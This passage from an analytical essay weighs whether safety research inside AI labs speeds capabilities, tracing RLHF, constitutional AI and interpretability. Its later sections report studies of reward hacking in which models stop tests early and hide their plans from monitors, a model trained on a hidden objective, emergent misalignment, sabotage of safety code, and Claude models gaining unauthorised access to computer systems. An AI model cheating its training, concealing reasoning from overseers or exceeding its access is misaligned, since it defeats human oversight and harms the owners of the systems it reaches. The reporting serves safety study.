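These results may be compatible. An exceptional newcomer could help people across a small city even if another thousand ordinary inventors in a large city do little for people outside their own firms. Jin and colleagues are probably the better guide to the Bay Area and London, since their method doesn't rely on a few arrivals in small places. In their data, only colleagues at the same firm clearly mattered, which is a reason to treat a safety team inside a lab very differently from a safety organisation that rents an office in San Francisco.

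Murata and Nakajima measured what local inventors gained from newcomers but did not compare it with what newcomers gained from local inventors. Jin and colleagues measured what each inventor gained from a larger group but did not compare gains across fields.

### Meetings between companies

A city can have thousands of inventors who never meet, so its size is a crude measure of contact. Atkin and colleagues measured meetings more directly with smartphone location data. They assigned a phone to a company if it spent at least 20 hours a month in the company's building. This gave them about 51,500 workers at patent-holding companies within 50 miles of Stanford University. They recorded a meeting when workers from two buildings spent at least ten minutes in the same square of about 150 by 150 metres during the same half-hour.

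Each square is roughly the size of a city block, so many of these "meetings" were between people who never spoke. But the researchers only needed to know which pairs of companies had staff who crossed paths more often. They then checked whether those companies cited each other's patents more.

A simple comparison of meetings and citations would have confused cause and effect, because engineers already building on another company's patent may arrange a meeting to discuss it. Atkin and colleagues needed encounters unrelated to shared research, so they looked at the companies' neighbours.

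The researchers used encounters between workers at neighbouring businesses to predict encounters between engineers at different technology companies, then tested whether the predicted part led to more citations. Suppose a caterer has its office near one technology company and a dental supplier near another. Neither sells to the other or cites its patents, so their staff have little reason to arrange meetings. If they often turn up in the same cafés anyway, the cause is probably the layout of homes, roads and cafés between the two places, which also brings the engineers together by chance. The researchers ignored neighbours' encounters within five kilometres of either technology company, in case a café had opened there to serve its engineers.

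They estimated that removing a quarter of all meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between companies by about 8%. If a quarter of office workers stayed at home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by about 5%. The estimates were similar for encounters during the working day and at other times, which they took as evidence that chance meetings matter. They suspect that most of the useful ones are between acquaintances, such as former classmates who meet in a coffee queue.

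The study does not show that knowledge flowed between unconnected industries. The caterer and the dental supplier only help to predict who meets, and the companies that exchange knowledge may do very similar work. The study also doesn't show whether meetings create new citations or move them from one company to another. An engineer who talks to someone at Intel might cite Intel instead of a rival whose patent was just as relevant.

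Their data record which company cites and which is cited, so in principle they could show which side gains more. But the main estimate is an average over all pairs. If meetings only ever led small companies to learn from large ones, the average could be the same as if both learned equally.

In the meeting model, this study is evidence about M, the number of meetings, more than about v_S and v_C. It suggests that ordinary features of a city, such as where people live and drink coffee, can change how much companies learn from each other. This conflicts with Jin and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from inventors at other firms. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. An engineer can learn of a neighbour's patent and cite it without inventing anything more.

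### Neighbours in the same building

*(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2022) studied 251 start-ups in one of the largest co-working spaces for technology companies in the United States. The management assigned offices at random, so founders could not choose to sit beside the people they most wanted to learn from. This removes the selection problem found in the studies of cities.

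The researchers looked at the software behind each start-up's website and recorded when the start-up adopted a tool that another start-up in the building already used. Close neighbours copied each other's tools more often, but the effect faded quickly with distance. Start-ups more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors.

Social contact seems to explain most of the effect. Close neighbours were more likely to attend the building's social events together, and start-ups learned the most from dissimilar start-ups they socialised with. This makes sense if similar companies already know the same tools. A safety team and an engineering team that sit together and talk may have more to teach each other than two safety teams would.

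The study offers this section's strongest evidence of cause and effect, but it measures the spread of simple knowledge about which web tools to use. A founder who hears a tool recommended over lunch can try it the same day. Learning to keep a large training run stable takes much longer, and a lab may forbid its staff to explain how. A lab could also lose a valuable lead over competitors by revealing a training method, whereas a start-up loses little by recommending a web tool.

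If 20 metres is roughly the right distance for research, "co-located" researchers can have very different amounts of contact. Two labs a few streets apart in King's Cross are much further apart than the start-ups that had stopped copying. A lab that puts its safety team on a separate floor may also lose much of the casual contact that a shared building is supposed to provide, although meetings, shared documents and common projects make up for some of this within one company.

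The researchers' measure of copying suggests that the exchange may be unequal, because a start-up can copy only what another already has, and one with more tools has more to offer. Capabilities teams have more staff and more engineering methods, so safety researchers would benefit most from this kind of exchange. But safety researchers might have fewer but much more valuable ideas, and counting copied tools would not show that difference in value.

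### How much the two fields have in common

None of these studies measures whether sharing a location helps one field more than another, but their results can still narrow the possibilities. How they apply here depends largely on whether safety and capabilities research behave like one field or two.

Jin and colleagues found a near-zero effect from other fields, which suggests that most contact between two truly separate fields helps neither. That result probably applies better to chemists and programmers, for example, than to AI researchers. Under Moretti's five fields, safety and capabilities researchers would both be in computer science. Both train neural networks, use much of the same software and read many of the same papers. A safety researcher who builds monitors for AI agents has plenty to discuss with the engineer who trains the agents, and the two may resemble the dissimilar start-ups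 that learned most from each other. Someone who studies how to verify a treaty has less to gain from talking to that engineer.

Moretti's formula can be used to estimate roughly what would happen if neighbours from both fields affected a researcher's output. Suppose a city has 23 to 34 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, the ratio from the staff counts, and that the elasticity is causal. The table compares each field's output with what it would be if the other field were absent from the city.

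| Value of a neighbour from the other field | Safety's gain | Capabilities' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as one from one's own field | 24–27% | 0.2–0.3% |
| One tenth as much | 8–11% | 0.02–0.03% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |

Safety researchers gain more from sharing a location because they start with few neighbours. Capabilities researchers already have a large cluster of their own, and adding a few safety researchers barely enlarges it. A large group therefore helps its small neighbours much more than they help it. This also explains Moretti's estimate that Microsoft raised the productivity of other computer scientists in Seattle by 8%, while the average firm raised its neighbours' productivity by only 0.3%.

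However, the size of the advantage comes from the formula, and nobody has observed it. The formula assumes that each extra neighbour adds less than the one before, which favours the smaller group. If Wiebe's null results are correct, the gains in all three rows could be close to zero. The formula also describes average output, so it would not capture the effect of a single safety idea that every capabilities team adopted.

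Safety researchers outside the labs publish much of their work, while the labs hold back more of theirs. Moving a safety organisation away from San Francisco may therefore reduce what its staff learn from the labs more than what the labs learn from them.

It might also do little to keep safety ideas away from capabilities teams. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, report that 80.7% of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other technology clusters. They argue that a firm can learn something from its neighbours in one city and pass it to its own staff in another, without anyone travelling. An idea that reaches a lab's London office could be in use in California the same day. The safety researcher who supplied it may have no way to find out how the lab used it.

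## How safety results have fed capabilities work

The public record is detailed enough to trace a few safety techniques from a research team into products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best documented, but people still disagree about how much it sped up AI development.

### How RLHF works

After its main training, a language model can only continue a text. If someone types a question, the model may add more questions instead of an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps:

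1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The first model answered new prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the first model so that it produced high-scoring answers more often.

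The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the original version of the method, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and with two points it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The model that writes the answers can then be trained on far more of them than people could rank.

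The result, InstructGPT, was much more useful than GPT-3. Labellers preferred its answers 85% of the time when both models were the same size, and they also preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3 itself. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original training. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to a similar assistant and reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training improved performance on almost all their language tests.

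### From two companies to one product

RLHF did not begin with safety researchers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues cite a long line of work on learning from human ratings and say they follow the same basic approach as a 2012 paper. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which a simulated robot or game player did better. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

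The paper gives two reasons for the work: the worry that AI systems will pursue goals that differ from ours, and the idea that reinforcement learning could do much more if it did not need a formula defining success.

Two of the six researchers listed OpenAI as their employer, three listed DeepMind and one listed none, so the basic method came from a collaboration between companies in San Francisco and London. The later work on language models depended much more on researchers sharing an employer. By Christiano's account, Alec Radford, who created OpenAI's first GPT model, helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which built the software for training language models on feedback while colleagues were building GPT-2. After a second project produced results that seemed ready to use in products, some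 of the team began to apply them, and this effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe.

That work led to InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team. Most of its training prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models. An outsider could read the 2017 paper but could not train GPT-3 or see what its users asked for.

When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The launch post acknowledges nine of the 20 people who wrote the InstructGPT paper, including Jan Leike, who by then led the alignment team. ChatGPT therefore drew on both the safety team's method and many of the people who knew how to use it.

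### What would have happened without the safety team

Oliver Habryka, who ran the Lightcone Offices, argued that RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck. In early 2023 he wrote that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been controlling what they said, and that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He added that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

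Christiano defends RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that more ambitious alignment methods also have to learn from expensive human judgements, and that researchers could not properly study how RLHF fails until someone had built it. He thinks the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He believes ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also expected others to develop RLHF once it was worth money.

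Comparing two older OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how much RLHF added. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano saw real but modest differences between them. A commenter who had tried text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data between the two models, so neither impression isolates the effect of RLHF.

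The InstructGPT experiments are more informative. About 73% of the time, labellers preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 that had only learned to imitate contractors' answers. That is a larger gap than "nearly as well" suggests, although it measures people's preferences and not how much they would pay. Models trained on instruction data that Google and others had compiled from public language tasks won only 27% to 30% of comparisons with the imitation model. Examples of what customers wanted mattered a great deal, with or without RLHF.

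John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave a similar account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. He thought someone who could fine-tune the underlying model, GPT-3.5, could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. This would have taken several rounds of people editing the model's answers and training it on the edits. He said this would not have been trivial and that the process somewhat resembles reinforcement learning.

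Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023, as an example of a product without RLHF. His example rested on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter replied that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

Google had already built chatbots, including LaMDA, and DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out. Sparrow is weaker evidence against Habryka's claim about other labs than it seems, because Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and co-wrote the Sparrow paper. Google's work on chatbots and instruction-following is better evidence that a product like ChatGPT would have appeared without OpenAI's safety team. It seems more likely that such a product would have come several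 months later than several years later.

The delay to the whole field would have been shorter, because research on larger models did not depend on ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, so the boom that followed the release could speed up only later models.

Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks for ChatGPT's effect on investment. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. Habryka's estimate is well above the two weeks that would cancel safety's advantage for a year in the meeting model. But if ideas like RLHF come only once a decade, canceling the advantage would take four months, which is more than either man estimated.

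One commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have helped safety much either. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. This is a fair answer, but it means that both fields got a head start of about the same length, so the comparison depends on which used it better. Christiano had hoped to move on quickly to methods in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers, but he later conceded that most of this work did not go well on models as small as GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore make little use of the early years, while OpenAI had a product ready when its models became good enough.

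RLHF may also have sped up capabilities by giving safety researchers a reason to build larger models. Dario Amodei, described on his website as a co-inventor of RLHF, led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before he became Anthropic's chief executive. He has said that the purpose of making the models larger was to make them smart enough for RLHF. In 2019 he told a journalist that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. His safety researchers worked with Radford on GPT-2, and they could hardly have trained such models without a lab's computers.

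Christiano considers work on large language models a stronger argument against safety researchers than RLHF itself. But they did not start that work. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and Radford's idea of training it to predict text was unrelated to alignment. Safety researchers probably made the larger models arrive sooner, and working at the same company as Radford contributed more to this than anything they had published.

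### Constitutional AI

RLHF needs a great deal of human labour, and labellers have to read harmful answers. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI that replaces much of this labour with a written list of principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. Researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model uses the principles to pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and researchers train a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness.

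Anthropic wanted to supervise AI systems through rules that people can read and change. But a model that can judge whether an answer is harmless can also judge whether it is clear or well argued, and it costs much less than a human judge. The method is therefore also useful to anyone who wants to build a better product.

Anthropic's paper was enough for labs abroad to take up the idea. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, China, cited the paper in its December 2024 report on the model DeepSeek-V3. It had V3 vote on the quality of answers and used the votes as feedback. DeepSeek said this greatly improved V3 on tasks without a single correct answer. In July 2025, Moonshot AI in Beijing described a related method for its model Kimi K2, in which the model compares its own answers using written criteria.

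Co-location probably mattered more when Anthropic developed the method, which required a model that could criticise its own answers sensibly. In 2022, few people outside the large labs could train one. But other labs would probably have tried AI feedback once their models were good enough, since the savings were obvious. Anthropic's researchers may have sped this up by months, but nobody has published an estimate.

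### Step-by-step supervision of reasoning

Process supervision scores each step of a model's reasoning, whereas RLHF usually scores the complete answer. The model therefore gets no credit for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. The safety argument is that people can then reward reasoning they understand and approve of, instead of whatever produces good results.

In 2023, OpenAI compared two ways of training a reward model, using school competition mathematics. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. A reward model trained on judgements of single steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, against 72% for one trained only on final answers. Leike and Schulman were among the researchers. OpenAI released 800,000 of the step judgements, so other labs could use the data without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

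Process supervision is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers were increasingly using the name "scalable oversight" for feedback on reasoning steps and for work that raised mathematics scores.

But process supervision may have contributed less to today's reasoning models than its early results suggested. In January 2025, DeepSeek listed it among the failed experiments in its report on R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The lab found it hard to define a step and to check each one automatically. R1 also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model. R1's reasoning improved mostly because DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers in mathematics and programming. Nathan Lambert's 2026 course slides on RLHF list this kind of training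 as a separate method for tasks a computer can check.

Judging the reasoning became useful again for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to check. In November 2025, DeepSeek described a model that learned to write proofs with the help of a second model that looked for gaps in the argument. The proof-writing model solved enough problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad for a gold medal. Wanting rigorous proofs is reason enough to try this method, even without a safety motive. OpenAI's paper and data may have saved DeepSeek some time, but DeepSeek would have arrived at a similar method anyway.

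### Interpretability in model design and training

One critic of Christiano's "under 1%" estimate expected interpretability to inspire better model designs and cited a 2022 paper on a design called H3 as an example. Earlier that year, Anthropic researchers had described induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it. H3's designers, most of them at Stanford University, used this kind of copying as a test to find out why some faster alternatives to the transformer were worse at language. The alternatives did badly, so the designers built a layer that could do this copying.

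The next year, the Mamba paper introduced a successor and used a similar test. Companies have since used Mamba in commercial models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, announced in December 2025, combine Mamba layers with ordinary transformer layers to process long texts faster.

Interpretability contributed only a small part of this. The faster alternatives came from a separate line of research, and their designers might have found the same weakness by testing them on ordinary text. The Stanford researchers worked in the same region as Anthropic, so they may have talked to its staff, but Anthropic had published everything they needed for the test.

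Since then, researchers have used interpretability more directly in training. In August 2025, researchers working with Anthropic described patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery or making things up. When they added an unwanted pattern during training, the model was less likely to learn the trait from bad examples and lost little of its general ability. A lab could use this method to train on valuable data that would otherwise teach the model unwanted traits.

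Goodfire went further in February 2026, training one of Google's open models with rewards based on signals inside the model that indicated whether a statement was true. This cut the number of made-up statements by about half, which makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

Training a model on readings from interpretability tools could make those tools less useful for safety. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one person imagined rewarding a model whenever a truth detector inside it gave a good reading. The commenter expected the model to learn partly how to satisfy the detector, which would make the detector a worse guide to whether the model was truthful. If this happened, a result from safety research would improve a product while weakening a tool that safety researchers need.

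Anyone can use a published description to repeat the work on open models, but only a lab's own staff and a few partners can study the internal workings of its most capable models. If interpretability teams have helped make those models more capable, the evidence is probably in internal documents.

### The "Safetywashing" study

In 2024, Ren and colleagues asked whether common safety tests measure anything different from capabilities. If a test mostly rewards general ability, a company can build a more capable model and present the higher score as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

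"Safetywashing" gives 26 chat models a capabilities score based on their results on 12 tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. The results are rescaled so that each test has the same average and spread. The score is the weighted sum of the 12 rescaled results that varies most between models, found by principal component analysis. It accounts for about 71% of the variation in the results. Llama-3 70B, one of the best open models at the time, scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

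They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They adjusted every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight research | 88.8% |
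| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
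| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capabilities. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. The strong negative correlation for WMDP is expected because a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology too.

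Small changes to a test could greatly change how closely its scores tracked accuracy. Scores on two common tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%. The first test also gives credit for correct answers, so better models score higher even if their confidence matches their accuracy no more closely.

Ren and other members of the group followed up in 2025 with MASK, a test that separates honesty from knowledge. It uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. Larger models were more factually accurate but no more honest. This result supports the 2024 study's advice to design safety tests that do not simply reward ability. No known study has repeated the full comparison with models from 2025 and 2026, so the figures in the table describe an older generation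 of models.

The study's correlations cannot show that safety research feeds capabilities, though they are sometimes treated as evidence of it. They compare finished models and contain no information about who invented a technique or who learned of it. Safety and capabilities scores can both rise simply because a company spends more on computing power. MT-Bench scores had a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used in training, slightly higher than their correlation with capabilities. Even among models without chat training, MT-Bench's correlation with capabilities was 64.2%, so the link does not depend on RLHF.

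A large flow of knowledge could also not show up in these figures. If every lab adopted a safety team's method and it improved all their models equally, the models would stay in the same order on every test. The correlations would not change, even though the method had helped the whole capabilities field.

Ren and colleagues go further than their data allow when they describe many scalable oversight methods as repackaged capabilities research. A researcher might use difficult reading questions to test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, because the known answers show when the judge is wrong. Scores on those questions would still rise with capabilities if someone used them to compare models. Ren and colleagues accept that a measure that is misleading across models can be useful for comparing techniques on one model.

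To measure how much a safety technique contributes to capabilities, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it, as Ouyang and colleagues did with GPT-3. They would also need to know when each lab adopted the technique, where the lab learned of it, and how soon it would have found a substitute. The labs could reconstruct some of this from their internal records, but none has published such a history.

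## What safety researchers gain inside AI companies

Safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic could develop RLHF and constitutional AI because they had access to a lab's models and computers. The same access helps with safety research that never reaches a product, and researchers elsewhere lack most of it.

### What staff can see and do

A safety researcher at a lab can study a new model weeks or months before the public gets it. They can search its training data, examine its internal workings and compare copies saved during training to find when an unwanted behavior began. Outsiders usually see only the finished model's answers. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning models in 2024, it hid the full reasoning they generated before answering.

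An experiment Anthropic published in March 2025 suggests how much access to a model's internals and training data can help safety researchers. The company's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit mistakes in the reward models that score answers during training. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate the size of the advantage, and the training data was unusually helpful because it included documents about the mistakes the model exploited.

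Engineering know-how is harder to trace because little of it appears in papers. In Jin and colleagues' study of inventors, only coworkers at the same firm clearly raised a person's output. A safety researcher at a lab can ask an engineer there which training tasks have loopholes and get an answer that the engineer could not share with a friend at another organisation.

Staff also hear about a new training method early enough to test how it affects a model's behaviour, and they see what models do on the company's own work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude, some of them during internal use by employees. Outsiders learn of such events only if the company tells them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

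Safety staff inside AI companies can get safeguards into products, though it is hard to judge from outside how much say they have in training and release. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research until early 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* quotes the letter in which he listed his successes, including developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and putting them into production. An outsider might have designed the same defences but could not have installed them in Claude.

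Safety researchers' influence on larger decisions is less clear. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Both decisions came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so public alarm may have influenced them as much as safety staff's arguments did.

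### Results from inside and outside

Research on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by cheating, shows what insiders and outsiders can each contribute. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that one of its reasoning models sometimes cheated on programming tasks during training, for example by making the test program stop before it had run the tests. A second model caught 95% of this kind of cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

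The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating. It kept cheating but stopped mentioning its plans, which made it harder to catch. In early 2025, hardly anyone outside a large lab could have retrained a model of that quality and read its private reasoning. The warning still matters because Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour in *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

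A group of mostly independent researchers, including Jan Betley and Owain Evans, made a related discovery in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, using a service OpenAI sells to its customers. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. OpenAI's researchers followed up in June by examining the model's internal activity, and found a pattern, associated with villainous characters in its training data, that largely controlled the effect.

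The outsiders had chosen the bad examples deliberately, so their experiment could not show whether ordinary training causes the same problem. Anthropic tested that in November 2025 with real programming tasks from its own training, chosen because models could cheat on them. It first told a model about ways to cheat. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other situations, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of this other bad behaviour, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad.

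In this case, outsiders found the problem first, using access that anyone could buy. Insiders then explained it and tested a remedy under realistic conditions. An outsider would have struggled to do that later work, but the labs might have taken longer to start it without the outsiders' paper.

Some outside organisations get part of the access that lab employees have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The AI Security Institute found a separate incident in its own tests of a version of Claude Mythos 5 that lacked the usual safeguards against hacking. An ordinary customer could not have run those tests. Anthropic then began a detailed analysis of the incidents and planned an independent review by METR.

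In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has begun working with them. The evaluators will check safety practices, report incidents and monitor the pace of development. They could learn much of what employees know without helping to build the next model. However, they will have less freedom than a research team to follow their own questions, and they cannot decide how the company trains its models.

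### Computing power for safety

Estimates of the number of safety staff at the labs vary widely, ranging from 15 to about 200 people for OpenAI. Figures for computing power are rarer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

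Other research therefore gets nearly 16 times as much computing power as safety. Across the field, there are roughly 23 to 34 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, so safety has a somewhat larger share of Anthropic's chips than of the field's researchers. However, one week is a small sample, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety.

Even a small share of a lab's computing power can cost more than an outside group could afford. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing for research, six percent of that is $600 million. Canada and Germany recently committed a little over $200 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and LawZero also has to pay its staff.

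Companies also use computing power to supervise their existing models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% overhead. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, because monitoring is mostly part of operating the models and may produce no new research.

Safety teams don't reliably get the resources they are promised. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned the next year and said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

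*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, giving safety more chips delays new capabilities if the chips come from capabilities research, but not if they come from customers. The delay gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

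In Gan's main example, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the lab goes at full speed. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody knows.

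Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing chips to safety research before it knows how well that research will work, unless the research also advances capabilities. Guaranteeing safety teams a share of chips is therefore a safer policy if their work does little to advance capabilities.

### The costs of working inside

A safety team at a company may drift towards working on whatever the next product needs. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company has a commercial reason to fix flattery and invented facts, which annoy customers today, but it doesn't yet have that reason to fix a flaw that would appear only in a much more capable system. Benton adds that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety because falling behind is so damaging.

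The drift is only partial. After its experiment on hidden reasoning, OpenAI warned against a tempting training method, and Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise did not improve any product. Sharma listed work on flattery and bioterrorism among his successes. But he wrote, in a passage quoted by Global News, that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is" to let values govern actions.

Safety staff also make their employer more credible, which helps it hire people to work on capabilities. Amodei describes part of this process in his own argument for Anthropic. He says many recruits join because the company is known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

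If Amodei is right, a good safety team improves standards at rival labs and also brings Anthropic talented staff, many of whom will make its models more capable. He acknowledges part of this drawback, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Research on risks can suggest ways to make models more capable. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and engineers can then reuse their prompts and tools. A lab that studies reward hacking learns how its model cheats on training tasks and can repair them, so the model learns more from them. Anthropic's remedy for the wider bad behaviour that reward hacking can cause also makes it less risky to keep using tasks that still have loopholes. Outsiders could publish the same findings, but a safety researcher's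 colleagues at the lab can apply them first, without waiting for a paper.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with him and said the company had no plan yet. Hubinger did not resign. Fortune (2026) quoted another Anthropic employee, Marks, as saying that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

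In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who founded LawZero, argues that people who put safety first should leave these companies. He accepts that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

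He has a stake in his advice, since LawZero wants to hire the people he addresses. His argument is also stronger for employees who train more capable models and privately worry about them than for safety researchers. By leaving, the first group would stop contributing directly to the race, but safety researchers would also lose the access that makes some of their best work possible.

Shortly before Bengio's appeal, Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. He thinks governments are unlikely to restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what they are doing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He also describes the dilemma of his former colleagues, who fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. That fear has some merit where safety skills are rare, but less if the lab can easily hire someone equally good, because the person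 who leaves then adds to safety research elsewhere while the lab loses little.

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about AI systems that might seek power or deceive their developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character and the constitution that describes how it should behave. Few jobs give a philosopher more direct influence over an AI system, because an employee can change a draft of the constitution and see how the model behaves after training on it, whereas a critic outside Anthropic can object to the published version.

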